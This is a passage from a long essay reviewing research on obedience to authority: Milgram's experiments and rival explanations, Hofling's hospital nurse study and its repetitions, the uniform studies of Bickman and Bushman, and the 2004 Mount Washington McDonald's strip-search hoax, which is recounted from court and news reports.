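The leading rival explanation is engaged followership, a theory from the social psychologists Alexander Haslam (not the Nick Haslam whose team pooled Milgram's conditions) and Stephen Reicher. *Questioning authority*, by Haslam, Reicher and Birney, is among the papers that set it out. On this view, participants heard two appeals, one from the experimenter on behalf of science and one from the learner on behalf of ordinary decency, and went with whichever they identified with more. Those who continued saw themselves as contributing to something worthwhile and accepted an unpleasant duty for its sake.

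To test the idea, Reicher, Haslam and the psychologist Joanne Smith described Milgram's variations to social psychologists and students and asked how far each would lead a participant to identify with the experimenter or with the learner. Milgram had found more obedience in the variations where the raters expected more identification with the experimenter, and less where they expected more with the learner. The study's weakness is that these ratings were guesses, made decades later, about how strangers had felt.

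*Shock Treatment*, from the same school, also argues from history. Scholars once saw Adolf Eichmann, who organized deportations to the death camps, as a dull official following orders, but later research portrays him as committed and using his initiative. Historians disagree in a similar way about the men who carried out the shootings.

A third group doubts that participants believed they were hurting anyone. Martin Orne and Charles Holland argued in 1968 that participants could tell something was wrong. The scientist beside them stayed calm while a man screamed in the next room, so a sensible person might conclude that the man was in no danger. Gina Perry, an Australian psychologist and writer, revived the argument after years of work in the Yale archive. She and her colleagues think Milgram's participants judged the situation reasonably well, and that those who truly believed the man was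 in pain mostly refused to continue. PsyPost's *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments casts doubts on his claims* (2019) quotes their conclusion that "empathy and altruism" were the dominant reactions.

### Whether participants believed in the shocks

Some months later, Milgram sent his participants a questionnaire that asked, among other things, whether they had believed the learner was getting shocks. He published the answers in his 1974 book. The last column of the table, calculated from his counts, gives the obedience rate among the people who chose each answer.

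| What the participant said he had believed | Disobeyed | Obeyed to the end | Share who obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully believed the shocks were painful | 230 | 139 | 38% |
| Had doubts, but thought them probably real | 83 | 75 | 47% |
| Was not sure | 22 | 18 | 45% |
| Had doubts, and thought them probably not real | 28 | 47 | 63% |
| Was certain they were not real | 5 | 11 | 69% |
| All | 368 | 290 | 44% |

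Participants who doubted that the shocks were real obeyed more often, as Perry would expect. Perry and three colleagues (2020) supported this with a 1962 analysis by Milgram's assistant Taketo Murata, which Milgram never published. Murata found that in 18 of the 23 conditions, participants who fully believed the shocks were real gave weaker shocks on average than the rest.

If everyone had behaved like the full believers, the overall obedience rate would have fallen from 44% to 38%. More than a third of convinced participants still gave what they thought were agonizing shocks. On these figures, disbelief accounts for some of Milgram's result, but not most of it.

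The answers may be wrong in either direction. Milgram had already told the men about the trick when they answered, and a man who had gone to 450 volts had a strong motive to say he had seen through it. But Orne pointed out that volunteers often hide their suspicions to avoid spoiling a study, so Milgram may have undercounted the doubters.

Matthew Hollander and Jason Turowetz analysed recordings of interviews that the actor playing the experimenter held with participants as soon as the session ended. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports that they studied 46 people who had obeyed and 45 who had refused. Most of those who had obeyed said they had not thought the learner was really being harmed, and few gave reasons that fit engaged followership.

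Participants could believe that the shocks were real and still think that the man was not being harmed. Many seem to have believed the experimenter's assurance that the shocks would do no lasting damage. If so, he had two kinds of authority, because they relied on him as an expert to tell them how dangerous the shocks were and as the man in charge to tell them what to do. This reading is less flattering to the participants than Perry's, because on this reading they trusted him despite hearing a man scream about his heart.

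Another way to test whether people obey only because they doubt the shocks are real is to use real ones. In 1972, Charles Sheridan and Richard King had students shock a puppy that they could see. Twenty of the 26 students, including all 13 women, went to the highest level. The current was much weaker than the labels claimed, and people may care less about a dog than a man, but the students could not have thought the puppy was faking its pain.

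### Which prods worked

Engaged followership explains the effect of the experimenter's prods better than it explains any other part of the procedure. "Please continue" is a request, and "The experiment requires that you continue" appeals to the research. Only the fourth prod, "You have no other choice, you must go on", is unmistakably an order. If people obey orders as such, it should have been the most effective. Robbins, in *Milgram's subjects were never aligned*, repeats Reicher and Haslam's claim that no participant continued after hearing it. The claim rests on Burger's replication, where fewer people continued with each successive prod and nobody did after the last. *Shock Treatment* describes a restaging with 14 professional actors, who stayed in character and did not know what was coming. They too almost always refused at the fourth prod.

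But the experimenter always used the prods in the same order, so only people who had already resisted three times heard the fourth, and they were the least likely to continue, whatever he said. Haslam, Reicher and Birney avoided this problem in a 2014 online study by giving each participant only one kind of prod. The task was to pick insulting adjectives for increasingly likeable groups of people. Participants who read that the experiment required them to continue got further than those who read that they had no choice.

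That removes the problem of order but also loses nearly everything else about Milgram's situation. Grzyb and Doliński (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, dismiss an online study that others cite as evidence for engaged followership. They argue that its participants hurt nobody, faced no moral dilemma and felt no real pressure from an authority. The criticism is fair as far as it goes, because it is easier to close a browser tab than to defy a scientist sitting beside you.

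The fourth prod may also have failed because it was false, an explanation that doesn't depend on any of the theories. Participants had heard that they could leave and keep their money, and some replied that they certainly did have a choice. People who hear such a claim have reason to check whether the speaker has the power he says he has. If the head of finance told the clerk that she was not allowed to resign, she would probably start to doubt other things he had told her.

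David Kaposi, a psychologist at the Open University, studied recordings of 140 of Milgram's sessions to find out what the experimenter had done. His paper, *Please continue* (2021), is named after the experimenter's mildest prod, which Kaposi found was by far the most common and almost always got the participant to go on. When the experimenter offered arguments instead, participants tended to quit at once. They also quit if he seemed rude. He hardly ever tried to inspire or bully them.

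This fits poorly with engaged followership, since we would expect a leader who wins people over to a cause to mention it. It fits the idea that authority works without reasons. In one session Kaposi describes, a woman who had just given a 405-volt shock heard nothing from the next room and asked whether the learner was all right. The experimenter said "Please continue", without answering her or giving her any reason to go on, and she announced 420 volts. But some of the contrast must come from who received which treatment, because the experimenter had no need to argue with people who were about to comply anyway.

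Some psychologists concluded that if hardly anyone followed a direct order, the experiments were not about obedience. Stephen Gibson, a social psychologist who has studied how participants argued with the experimenter, rejects that conclusion. His paper *Obedience without orders* examines one participant who went to the end although the experimenter never gave him a direct order. Gibson argues that the man obeyed demands built into the arrangement itself, with its switches, its list of words and its silent scientist. Most obedience at work also happens without direct orders, as when a clerk fills binders each morning without being told to.

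### How participants argued, and how they treated the memory test

Recordings of Milgram's experiments make it hard to believe that people in the agentic state stop attending to the victim, as his theory implies. *Analysis of audio recordings sheds new light* (Dolan, 2016) reports on a study of 117 recordings that found resistance among both obedient and defiant participants. Obedient participants also hesitated, protested and asked the experimenter to check on the learner. Defiant participants differed mainly in saying outright, and usually early, that they were going to stop.

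Milgram's recordings include participants who tried to help the learner by reading the correct answer more loudly than the others. *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication* measured this by comparing 40 people who gave shocks to a computer-generated learner with 20 who read out the same words without going through the experiment. Those giving shocks put more stress on the right answer. People whom the researchers had led to identify more strongly with the science helped more and hesitated longer before pressing the button, so identifying with the experimenter's purpose apparently did not make them indifferent to the learner.

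The newest re-analysis counts against both theories. Kaposi and David Sumeghy (2026) examined what participants did besides pressing the switch. For each wrong answer, the teacher was supposed to complete five steps: read the question, judge the answer, announce the voltage, give the shock, and read out the correct answer. Petrova (2026), in *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments*, reports that they analysed 136 recordings from four conditions close to Milgram's standard version and found no fully obedient participant who followed the procedure from start to finish. On average, obedient participants broke it in 48.4% of their shock sequences, compared with 30.6% for those who eventually refused.

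The most common violation in obedient sessions was reading the next question while the learner was still screaming. The learner could not have heard the question, so he was bound to get it wrong and receive another shock. According to Robbins's account of the paper, obedient participants did this in 28.7% of the sequences with protests, and defiant participants did it in 9.4%. The experimenter had told participants to follow the procedure exactly but hardly ever corrected them.

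Defiant participants left before the later part of the session, when violations were most common, which may explain some of the gap in the overall rates. It can't explain the difference in talking over the learner, because the people who went on to obey did this more than those who went on to defy in every sequence in which he protested.

These participants carried out the one step that the experimenter insisted on and neglected the rest. Someone who continued out of devotion to science should have cared whether the memory test was producing usable results, and someone who had become the experimenter's careful instrument should have followed his instructions properly. People who thought the task was a sham might well have rushed through it, but so might frightened people who wanted it to be over. Kaposi and Sumeghy accept that recordings can't distinguish between the two.

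They interpret the experimenter's silence as coercive control, a concept from research on domestic abuse. In their view, when he stopped enforcing the rules, the scientific justification was lost and only the expectation of further shocks remained. This stretches the term considerably, since he threatened no penalty and participants could leave with their fee. The tapes support the narrower claim that once people had accepted him as the man in charge, he did not have to maintain the experiment's scientific purpose to keep them obeying.

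### Responsibility under orders

Milgram's theory also says that people who obey feel less responsible. He tested this by asking participants to divide responsibility for the shocks among the experimenter, the learner and themselves. Obedient participants did accept less responsibility than defiant ones, 36% compared with 48%, but the two groups gave the experimenter almost the same share, about 38% and 39%. Obedient participants instead put more of the blame on the learner, 25% compared with 13%. The theory does not predict this shift of blame to the learner, and since Milgram asked afterwards, it may just be self-justification.

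The neuroscientist Emilie Caspar and her colleagues (2016) used a measure that does not depend on what people say about themselves. Pairs of women took turns as agent and victim. In some trials the agent freely chose whether to earn a few pence by pressing a key that took money from her partner or gave her partner a real, mildly painful shock. In others the experimenter stood beside the agent and told her which key to press. A tone sounded a fraction of a second after the key press, and the agent estimated the gap. People usually perceive the effect of a voluntary action as coming sooner than the effect of a movement someone else causes, so researchers use the estimated gap as an indirect sign of how far a person feels that she caused what happened.

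The gap seemed longer under orders. The women also said they felt less responsible, and their brain activity showed a weaker response to the tone. In a later brain-scanning study (2020), Caspar's team found that regions that respond to other people's pain were less active when participants gave a shock under orders than when they chose to give the same shock.

Nobody in these experiments could suspect a trick, since each participant had felt the shocks herself. The experiments are therefore the best evidence that something like Milgram's agentic state exists, but they don't show that it causes obedience. The shocks were mild, both women had agreed to them, and almost everyone complied, so the researchers could not compare those who obeyed with those who refused. Having a free choice may also shorten the perceived gap by itself. If so, instructions from anyone, or from a screen, would have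 the same effect as instructions from an authority.

In another experiment, participants reported more agency and responsibility, not less, after supposedly killing a bug on an experimenter's orders. *Conflict experience and resolution underlying obedience to authority*, which reports the experiment, defines obedience as a conflict between a demand and a person's own values that the person resolves in the authority's favour. The experimenter told participants to drop live bugs into a coffee grinder that was secretly rigged to spare them, and those who complied were distressed. A reduced sense of agency therefore does not seem necessary for obedience, though it may make obeying easier to bear.

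### Whether obedience depends on accepting a purpose

Each of the three explanations fits only some of the evidence. Disbelief that the shocks were real accounts for part of the obedience rate. The agentic state fits Caspar's measurements but not the behaviour of participants who argued, wept or tried to signal the right answer to the learner. Engaged followership explains why obedience varied between conditions and why the fourth prod failed, but it does not easily explain why people who supposedly believed in the memory test ruined it.

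The argument about persuasion depends partly on which explanation is closest to the truth. If Milgram was right, an authority needs only a recognized position and perhaps to be in the room. If Perry is right, the experiments show more about people's readiness to accept a reassuring account of the facts than about their willingness to do harm. An authority would then be most dangerous where its subordinates can't see the results of their actions.

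Of the explanations for obedience, engaged followership best supports the view that influence has a ceiling. If people follow only an authority whose purpose they share, someone must first have won them over to that purpose, so obedience depends partly on persuasion. An agent that could not persuade anyone would eventually run out of followers. Some experiments support the premise about shared purpose. *Engaged followership and toxic science* presented the same online task to some people as neuroscience and to others as social science, on the theory that neuroscience seems more like real science. In two studies, the neuroscience group continued for longer. A third study, run in the spring of 2020, did not find the effect.

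Even if the theory is right, people can accept an institution's purpose without endorsing what it asks them to do. Participants could think well of science and still call the shocks senseless, as some did while giving them. The clerk may want the company's accounts in good order and still think the binders are a waste of time. Most people who worry about persuasion would say she had been persuaded only if she changed her mind about the binders.

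Participants arrived with a respect for science learned at school and from newspapers, so the experimenter only had to put on a grey coat and did not have to persuade them himself. Anyone who takes over a post in a trusted institution inherits this kind of goodwill. Limited skill at arguing would restrict the experimenter only where no institution had already earned people's trust, or where people noticed that his orders departed from its purpose.

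It is unclear how visible the departure has to be, but the evidence suggests that people are not very demanding. Grzyb and Doliński cite recent work in which participants obeyed just as often when the word test was commercial market research as when it was pure science. The French contestants went on shocking a man to help develop a game show. A defender of engaged followership could answer that people can identify with a company or a television programme too, but if helping to test a game show counts as a shared cause, the theory no longer rules out very much. In all of these experiments, people had volunteered to help. A harder test would use an authority whose purpose the participants reject, such as a researcher working for a company they despise.

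## The hospital nurse experiment and its repetition

In 1966 the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and four colleagues published a study of nurses who, unlike Milgram's participants, did not know they were in an experiment. Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* describes the study in detail.

### The telephone call

The researchers telephoned 22 nurses on night duty at a psychiatric hospital, each alone on a ward. The caller introduced himself as Dr Smith from the psychiatry department, whom none of them had met. He asked the nurse to look in the medicine cabinet for Astroten, a drug the researchers had invented. The box held sugar pills. Its label set a maximum of 10 mg a day, but Dr Smith ordered 20 mg for a patient called Mr Jones. He told her that he was very short of time but would be on the ward in about ten minutes, and would sign the form authorizing the drug then.

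A nurse had four reasons to refuse:

- Hospital rules did not allow nurses to give medicine on a telephoned instruction.
- Astroten was not on the ward's stock list.
- The dose was twice the maximum on the box.
- The nurse could not tell whether the caller was a doctor at all.

A hidden observer stepped in once a nurse had the medicine and was approaching the patient. The trial also ended if the nurse refused, became upset, went to get advice, or had done nothing after ten minutes. Twenty-one of the 22 nurses went to give the dose. Only one asked who Dr Smith was and why he was on the ward.

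Dr Smith used none of Milgram's prods and gave his order only by telephone. When Milgram's experimenter gave his orders by telephone, fewer than a quarter of participants obeyed fully. The nurses, though, told interviewers afterwards that doctors often gave orders this way and became seriously annoyed if a nurse refused. Such orders were within the nurses' zone of acceptance even though they were against the rules, which suggests that the zone depends more on what people are used to than on what the rules allow.

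About half of the 21 said they had not noticed that the dose was too high. The rest had noticed, but assumed that a doctor's dose must be safe. So only about ten nurses knowingly set out to give twice the maximum, far fewer than the usual summary implies. The others may have been rushing, or may have felt that the order left nothing to check. Some may also have read the label and carried on, but found it easier to tell an interviewer that they had missed it. According to JoVE, a publisher of science videos, the nurses reported embarrassment, mild anxiety and guilt.

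### What other nurses said they would do

Hofling's team also described the situation to 21 student nurses and 12 graduate nurses at another hospital and asked what they would do. All the students and 10 of the graduates said they would refuse. According to JoVE, several of the investigators had not expected many nurses to comply either.

This comparison is flawed because the people answering were not the people who took the call, most of them were students, and nobody was hurrying them. But the gap remains large without the students. At most 2 of 12 graduates expected to give the drug, while 21 of 22 nurses on the wards went to give it, a difference far too large to be chance.

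A more serious problem is that a written description puts the label and the dose side by side, so readers can't miss the overdose. About half of the nurses on the wards said they had missed it. Part of the gap is therefore due to attention rather than courage. Attention can't explain all of it, because the other half saw the overdose and went ahead.

The people Milgram consulted had made the same mistake about strangers in a laboratory, but Hofling's respondents made it about their own work, which they knew well. If a hospital had asked its nurses whether they would question a dangerous order, it would have concluded that its patients were safe. The nurses on the wards probably held much the same opinions about overdoses as those who filled in the questionnaire, and Dr Smith could get them to obey without changing those opinions.

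Knowing about the research doesn't seem to correct the error. Simply Psychology describes a 2025 study in which Mazzocco and colleagues had 414 adults read about Milgram's experiment and predict what would happen. They expected much less obedience than Milgram had found, and less from themselves than from others. The researchers told half of them the real figure of 65%, but this did not significantly change their predictions for themselves.

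### Rank and Jacobson's version

In 1977 Rank and Jacobson published a repetition that they considered closer to ordinary hospital practice. They telephoned 18 nurses and ordered an overdose of Valium, a common tranquillizer. Two prepared to give it. The other 16 tried to check whether the order was correct, according to the Amsterdam magazine Spiegeloog.

| | Hofling and colleagues | Rank and Jacobson |
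|---|---|---|
| Caller | A doctor's name that the nurses did not know | The name of a real doctor whom they knew |
| Drug | Astroten, invented for the study | Valium, which they knew |
| Colleagues | Nobody at hand | Free to consult |
| Went to give the overdose | 21 of 22 (95%) | 2 of 18 (11%) |

Both samples are small, but the results are far apart even allowing for chance. Hofling's figure is compatible with a true compliance rate of about 77% or more, and Rank and Jacobson's with about 35% or less.

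The use of a doctor's name that the nurses knew is the least likely explanation for the drop in obedience. Nurses have more reason to accept an order from a doctor they know than from a stranger, so this change should have raised obedience if it had any effect. It might have lowered obedience only by making the doctor easier to question.

That leaves the familiar drug and the colleagues. Nurses who know Valium can tell for themselves that a dose is too high. Colleagues could inform a nurse who didn't know, but they could also make it easier to refuse. When two fellow teachers quit Milgram's experiment, obedience fell sharply, even though they had told the participant nothing new about the shocks.

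Rank and Jacobson concluded that nurses who know a drug's toxic effects and can interact naturally with others will not give an overdose merely because a doctor orders it. Their evidence supports the two conditions together, but it can't show which mattered more, because all 18 nurses had both. Separating them would require two more groups, one with a familiar drug and no colleagues to consult, and another with an unfamiliar drug and colleagues available.

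Hofling's nurses could have gone to get advice, but at most one of them did. People usually ask for a second opinion when something already looks wrong to them, and nurses who knew nothing about Astroten had little except the label to alert them. This suggests that familiarity with the drug came first and prompted nurses to consult others. However, it is much easier to ask someone at the next cabinet than to go looking for help at night while a doctor waits on the line, so having colleagues nearby may also have mattered.

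A more recent simulation suggests that having colleagues present is not enough to stop people from following a wrong order. In *Errors During Resuscitation*, Delaloye, Tobler and colleagues (2017) had 48 hospital teams treat a simulated infant with a dangerously fast heartbeat. Partway through, an actor playing a senior doctor came in and ordered procainamide, a drug for abnormal heart rhythms, at the wrong dose and by the wrong method. Half of the teams followed the order, although every member had colleagues present. But the senior doctor was with them and the infant was in immediate danger, so they had much less chance to confer than Rank and Jacobson's nurses did.

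Both sets of conditions occur on real wards. Nurses interviewed for *A grounded theory of the implementation of medical orders by clinical nurses* typically checked doctors' orders, often in pairs, but on busy wards they sometimes skipped the check and relied on routine.

### Deference to expertise and deference to rank

Hofling's nurses may have trusted the doctor's judgment rather than followed an order they did not endorse. A nurse can defer to a doctor's expertise (theoretical authority) or to his rank (practical authority), and most doctors have both. If the nurses believed that Dr Smith knew more than they did about Astroten, they were acting like a driver who follows a mechanic's advice about brakes. Gizmodo adds that, unlike Milgram's participants, they had reason to think that withholding the drug might do as much harm as giving it.

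There is good evidence for this reading. The nurses who noticed the overdose said they had trusted the doctor's dose. Deference also nearly disappeared when the nurses understood the drug, as we would expect if they had been relying on the doctor for knowledge they lacked.

But expertise can explain only why the nurses accepted the dose. Even a doctor who knows everything about a drug has no right to waive the rule against telephoned orders or to add a medicine to the ward's stock. When nurses explained why they broke the telephone rule, they talked about habit and doctors' tempers, which relate to rank. Fear of an angry doctor is also a mild form of coercion. The nurses inferred the caller's expertise only from his title, which nearly all of them took on trust.

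Real impostors have exploited this. Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* recounts several cases that the Institute for Safe Medication Practices reported in 2008. In one, a teenager who worked at a hospital answered pages meant for on-call doctors and issued orders for six patients, including some for the blood thinner heparin. Staff did not catch him right away because the orders were medically appropriate. In another, a friend of a patient with AIDS telephoned an order for insulin, apparently to end the patient's life.

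The distinction therefore matters less to the argument about persuasion than it first seems. The nurses who trusted the dose did come to believe that 20 mg was safe, and persuasion works by changing beliefs. But Dr Smith never said the dose was safe or gave any reason to think so. The nurses inferred this themselves because a doctor had ordered it, so the caller needed no skill at argument.

### Orders that staff believed were wrong

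The two kinds of deference are easier to tell apart when the subordinate already thinks the doctor is mistaken than they are in Hofling's study. For *When Nurses Obey or Defy Inappropriate Physician Orders* (1995), Krackow and Blass sent questionnaires to 500 registered nurses, asking each to recall the most recent time they had carried out or refused an order they felt might harm the patient. Nurses who carried out such an order can hardly have been relying fully on the doctor's judgment of the facts.

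Krackow and Blass found no significant differences in background or circumstances between nurses who had complied and those who had refused. Both groups saw doctors' power mainly as legitimate authority. But they assigned responsibility for the possible harm differently, in a way that fitted Milgram's agentic state. The nurses were relying on memory, however, and one who had followed a harmful order had an obvious motive to hold the doctor responsible. The study also can't show how often nurses comply, because each nurse chose a single incident to describe.

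In *A behavioural study of obedience in health professional students*, Violato, Witschen and colleagues (2021) had 59 trainee paramedics and respiratory therapists individually assist an actor playing a senior doctor. He kept failing to get a breathing tube into a mannequin while its oxygen level fell, and he brushed off questions and offers of help. The researchers counted only direct challenges, such as telling him he had to stop. Thirty-eight students challenged him directly and 21 did not, although all had practised speaking up about two weeks earlier.

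According to the researchers, every student realized that the doctor was doing something wrong and that the patient was in danger. Some of the actors playing the doctor were so unsure of the procedure that students pointed out their errors. One student remarked that the tube looked the wrong way round. These students still didn't tell the doctor to stop, and trust in the doctor's skill doesn't explain why. But they were tolerating a mistake, which is easier than making one on someone else's instructions, and most of them kept hinting at the problem. Students who never challenged the doctor read the oxygen level aloud more often than those who did.

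In half the sessions, an actor playing the patient's distraught sister was in the room. The researchers meant her to distract the students and expected fewer challenges. Among the respiratory therapy students, 17 of 20 challenged the doctor when the sister was there and 6 of 20 when she was not. She may have drawn their attention to how quickly the patient was getting worse. She also pleaded on the patient's behalf, and Milgram's participants obeyed less when they were closer to the learner.

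Rank can also influence people through a doctor's manner. In Delaloye's simulation, teams were more likely to follow the wrong order when the actor behaved more hierarchically. A commanding manner may make a doctor seem better informed about procainamide, even though it adds nothing to his knowledge. The rate at which teams followed the order also differed between participating sites, so local habits may matter as much as the individual doctor.

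The doctor in Violato's study had one scripted reply to anyone who pressed him, that it was "ultimately my responsibility for what happens here". Dr Smith's promise to sign the form had given Hofling's nurses a similar assurance. Some students said "ok" and backed away from the bed. All 21 students who never challenged the doctor had heard the sentence, as had 28 of the 38 who did. The other ten intervened before he could finish saying it, so comparing the two groups may overstate the sentence's effect. A few students used his claim of responsibility to argue back. One replied that the patient was their responsibility too, and went on to challenge him.

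## Uniforms, titles and orders given by telephone

The nurses in Hofling's study obeyed a man who called himself a doctor, and hardly any of them checked that he was one. Titles and uniforms are easy to fake. The American psychologists Leonard Bickman and Brad Bushman each tested how much a uniform alone affects obedience by sending assistants into the street in different clothes to give strangers the same small orders.

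### A guard, a milkman and a civilian

*The Social Power of a Uniform* (Bickman, 1974) describes an experiment in which a man dressed as a civilian, a milkman or a guard told passers-by to pick up a paper bag, give a dime to a stranger, or move away from a bus stop. The guard's uniform was grey, looked like a police officer's and had a badge, according to Police1, a news site for police officers. Each of the 153 people in the experiment saw one outfit and heard one order, according to Save My Exams' *Situational Factors Research (OCR GCSE Psychology)*, so there were only about 17 people for each combination.

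People obeyed the guard more often than the milkman or the civilian, but later accounts differ on how much more often. In Lead Apparel's *Respect My Authority!*, an article by a clothing supplier, 82% picked up the bag for the guard, 64% for the milkman and 36% for the civilian, while 89% gave the dime for the guard and 33% for the civilian. Put This On's *The Roots And Perception Of Police Uniforms* (2020) gives overall rates of 38% for the guard, 19% for the civilian and 14% for the milkman. These accounts can hardly both be right, since rates of 82% and 89% on two of the three orders would not average out at 38%. In both, people obeyed the guard at least twice as often as the civilian. The milkman did better than the civilian only in the first, so it is unclear whether a uniform without authority has any effect.

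A guard has no authority to tell people on a public street what to do with their change, but the passers-by in Bickman's experiment do not seem to have considered what a guard is responsible for.

Bickman then tested whether people obeyed because they feared what the guard might do. He repeated the order about the dime with 48 people, and in some trials the guard walked away after giving it, which made no difference to whether people obeyed. Fear of a penalty should have faded once he left, so Bickman concluded that the guard's power most likely came from legitimacy.

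With so few people, though, a drop of 20 percentage points could easily have gone undetected. Handing over a dime also takes only a few seconds, and people have little reason to change their minds once the guard has turned his back. The experimenter's absence mattered more in Milgram's laboratory, where participants badly wanted to stop.

Bickman's own questionnaires also cast doubt on his explanation. College students did not rate the guard as more powerful or more legitimate than the milkman or the civilian, and Save My Exams notes that students predicted less obedience than he had found. People may respond to a guard's legitimacy without being aware of it, or they may simply obey out of habit, which researchers then describe as a response to legitimacy.

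### Firefighters, business suits and shabby clothes

Bushman tried the parking-meter order on 150 pedestrians in 1984. The NZ Herald reports that 82% obeyed a man in a firefighter's uniform, 50% when he wore a business suit and 45% when he wore shabby clothes. In 1988 Bushman had a woman give the order. She raised her hand, told the passer-by that a driver's meter had run out and the driver had no change, and ordered, "Give him a nickel!" According to the blog *Behaviour Change* (2014), 72% obeyed her when she wore a uniform, compared with 48% and 52% when she wore two other outfits, one suggesting high status and the other no authority.

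The business suit therefore had little or no effect on obedience. A prosperous-looking stranger may impress people, but he holds no position that entitles him to give them orders.

About half of the pedestrians paid even when the person giving the order had no sign of authority. Many of them probably endorsed the order because they thought it was decent to help a stranded driver. The uniform accounts only for the increase above that rate, which was 37 percentage points in 1984 and between 20 and 24 in 1988. Bushman tried to separate these motives by asking people afterwards why they had paid, and sorted their answers into altruism, compliance, unquestioned obedience and unclear replies. This method relies on people knowing their own reasons, and Bickman's students give some cause to doubt that they do.

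Firefighters have no more authority over parking than guards do, but people tend to like and trust them, so goodwill may explain part of the effect. The assistants also knew what they were wearing and may have spoken with more conviction in uniform.

Later evidence is thinner. In *Psychological Influence of the Police Uniform*, a review for the FBI's magazine, Johnson (2001) still held that the uniform conveys its wearer's power and authority. Police1 describes an experiment in which drivers broke far fewer turning rules at a junction when someone in a police-style uniform stood on the corner, although the uniform had no badge and was not that of a local force. Fear of a fine could explain this just as well as legitimacy. *Dressed to Influence*, a student study by Damon modelled on Bickman's and Bushman's, found that participants followed directions more accurately when the experimenter dressed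 casually. Damon suggests that professional clothes made people anxious, or that attitudes to dress had relaxed since the 1980s. Bushman had also found that a suit had little effect, so this result is only weak evidence against the influence of uniforms.

### The call to Mount Washington

Between 1994 and 2004, a man telephoned fast-food restaurants and a few shops across the United States, claimed to be a police officer, and got managers to detain and strip-search employees. Judge Acree (2009), in *McDonald's Corporation v. Louise Ogborn*, an opinion of the Kentucky Court of Appeals, reports more than thirty successful hoaxes at McDonald's restaurants alone. ABC News' *Strip-Search Case Closed?* (2006) describes others at Burger King and Taco Bell. The rate of obedience can't be calculated from these numbers because they leave out the managers who hung up. The caller could try another restaurant,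 and police in Massachusetts were looking for a man who had called three Wendy's in one day.

On 9 April 2004 the caller reached Donna Summers, an assistant manager at the McDonald's in Mount Washington, Kentucky. He said he was investigating the theft of a purse or wallet and described a female employee. Summers thought the description fitted Louise Ogborn, who was 18 and had just finished a shift. According to ABC News, he also said that he had the store manager on another line. Over more than three hours, he gave instructions to one person after another:

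- Summers told Ogborn that she could either submit to a search in the office or face arrest and a search at the police station. Ogborn chose the office. Summers had her empty her pockets and hand over her phone, then had her undress gradually and took the clothes away.
- Kim Dockery, another assistant manager, gave Ogborn an apron to cover herself and went back to work.
- Jason Bradley, a cook, came in to watch Ogborn. The caller wanted him to make her drop the apron. He refused, told Summers in strong language that the situation was unacceptable, and returned to the kitchen.
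- Walter Nix, Summers's fiancé, did not work at the restaurant but came because the caller had told her to send for him. He stayed for nearly two hours and followed instructions that ended in sexual assault.
- Thomas Simms, a maintenance man, took the telephone next. The caller made the same demand about the apron, and Simms refused too.

Summers then rang the store manager, who said she had been asleep. The hoax was over.

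Nix pleaded guilty to sexual abuse and other crimes and received five years in prison. Summers lost her job and got probation for unlawful imprisonment. In her plea, she accepted that the evidence could convict her but did not admit guilt. A jury acquitted the Florida man accused of making the call, though Associated Press (2006) reported that the calls apparently stopped after his arrest.

Ogborn sued McDonald's and won about $1.1 million in compensation and $5 million in punitive damages. The jury also awarded Summers $1.1 million because the company had not warned her about the hoax. The appeal court reduced Summers's award to $500,000, saying that some of her distress could fairly be attributed to her own lapses in judgment.

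### Why the caller succeeded

Acree notes that the expert witnesses all attributed the events to a strong human instinct to obey perceived authority. That cannot be the whole explanation, because two of the people who spoke to the caller refused him. It also doesn't fit Ogborn, who objected throughout. Summers had taken her clothes, someone stood between her and the door, and she was threatened with arrest. The caller could coerce her in this way only through people who were already obeying him.

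The opinion records no threat against Summers. She took the caller's word that he was a policeman without seeing a badge, and he did not need a faked voice like those fraudsters now use to impersonate executives. McDonald's had trained its staff to cooperate with the police, so a request from an officer probably fell within her zone of acceptance.

Courts do not always expect people to check, either. Acree cites a 1949 Kentucky case in which a railway inspector claiming to be a detective ordered a man into a car. The court held that the man did not have to ask whether the order was within the inspector's authority. But that man had only submitted to a false officer himself, whereas Summers and Nix faced criminal charges for what they did to someone else on a false officer's instructions.

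The requests also grew in small steps. If the caller had begun by asking Summers to leave a naked employee alone with her fiancé, she would surely have hung up. He began with a description of a suspect, then moved on to the contents of Ogborn's pockets. Once Summers had taken the clothes away, Ogborn could hardly leave, and somebody had to sit with her. Summers had a restaurant to run, so sending for her fiancé may have looked like a practical solution. Each step created a problem that the next seemed to solve. As in Milgram's laboratory, stopping would also have meant admitting that the previous step was wrong.

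The psychologists Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser measured the effect of a small first request in 1966. They asked people to let a group of men they did not know into their homes for two hours to go through their household products. Macmillan Learning reports that 22% agreed if nobody had approached them before, compared with 52.8% of those who had earlier answered some survey questions and 33.3% of those who had agreed to answer questions but were never asked any. Doing the small favour therefore seems to have mattered more than promising it. Macmillan's textbook chapter *Compliance* presents techniques of this kind as a way to influence people over whom one has no authority, but the caller combined one with a claim to authority.

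Bradley and Simms provide a rough test of whether the gradual steps mattered. Both came in late, and the caller soon asked them to do something he had led Summers to gradually. Both refused. Nix also came in late, but he obeyed. The caller had nearly two hours to increase his demands on Nix, who may also have had motives of his own. Nix testified that the caller seemed to have "control of his mind", but he was convicted of sexual abuse and so had an obvious reason to say this.

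The caller claimed to have the store manager on another line, which discouraged the simplest check. Summers had no reason to phone a manager who apparently knew already, and refusing the caller would have meant defying her own boss. Hofling's Dr Smith had told the nurses he would sign later, whereas this caller claimed to have approval already.

Summers also had little chance to think. The Associated Press describes a single conversation lasting three and a half hours. It was a busy Friday night, according to ABC News, and she kept having to leave the office to check on the restaurant. Ogborn says she asked Summers to call the police and was told that they were still waiting for the officer. Summers denies this. An outsider could end such a hoax unintentionally, as happened at a Florida grocery in 2003 when another manager came into the office to fetch some keys.

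Bradley's refusal at Mount Washington changed nothing, perhaps because he walked away without phoning anyone. Simms told Summers what the caller wanted him to do, and she recalls answering, "Do what?" By then, several other employees had also decided that the call was a fraud. Until then, the caller had dealt with people one at a time. Summers learned only later that Nix had assaulted Ogborn.

Warnings about such calls were available. McDonald's says in ABC News' *McDonald's Response* (2005) that its manual told staff never to search anyone and to ring the local police if a caller asked for a search. None of the Mount Washington employees ABC News interviewed remembered seeing these instructions. The appeal court found evidence that the company had deliberately chosen not to train or warn its managers. Overlawyered's *Bizarre Hoaxes On Restaurants Trigger Lawsuits* (2004) lists newspaper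 coverage from the ten days before the call, including a report that the restaurant industry was warning its members about the hoax.

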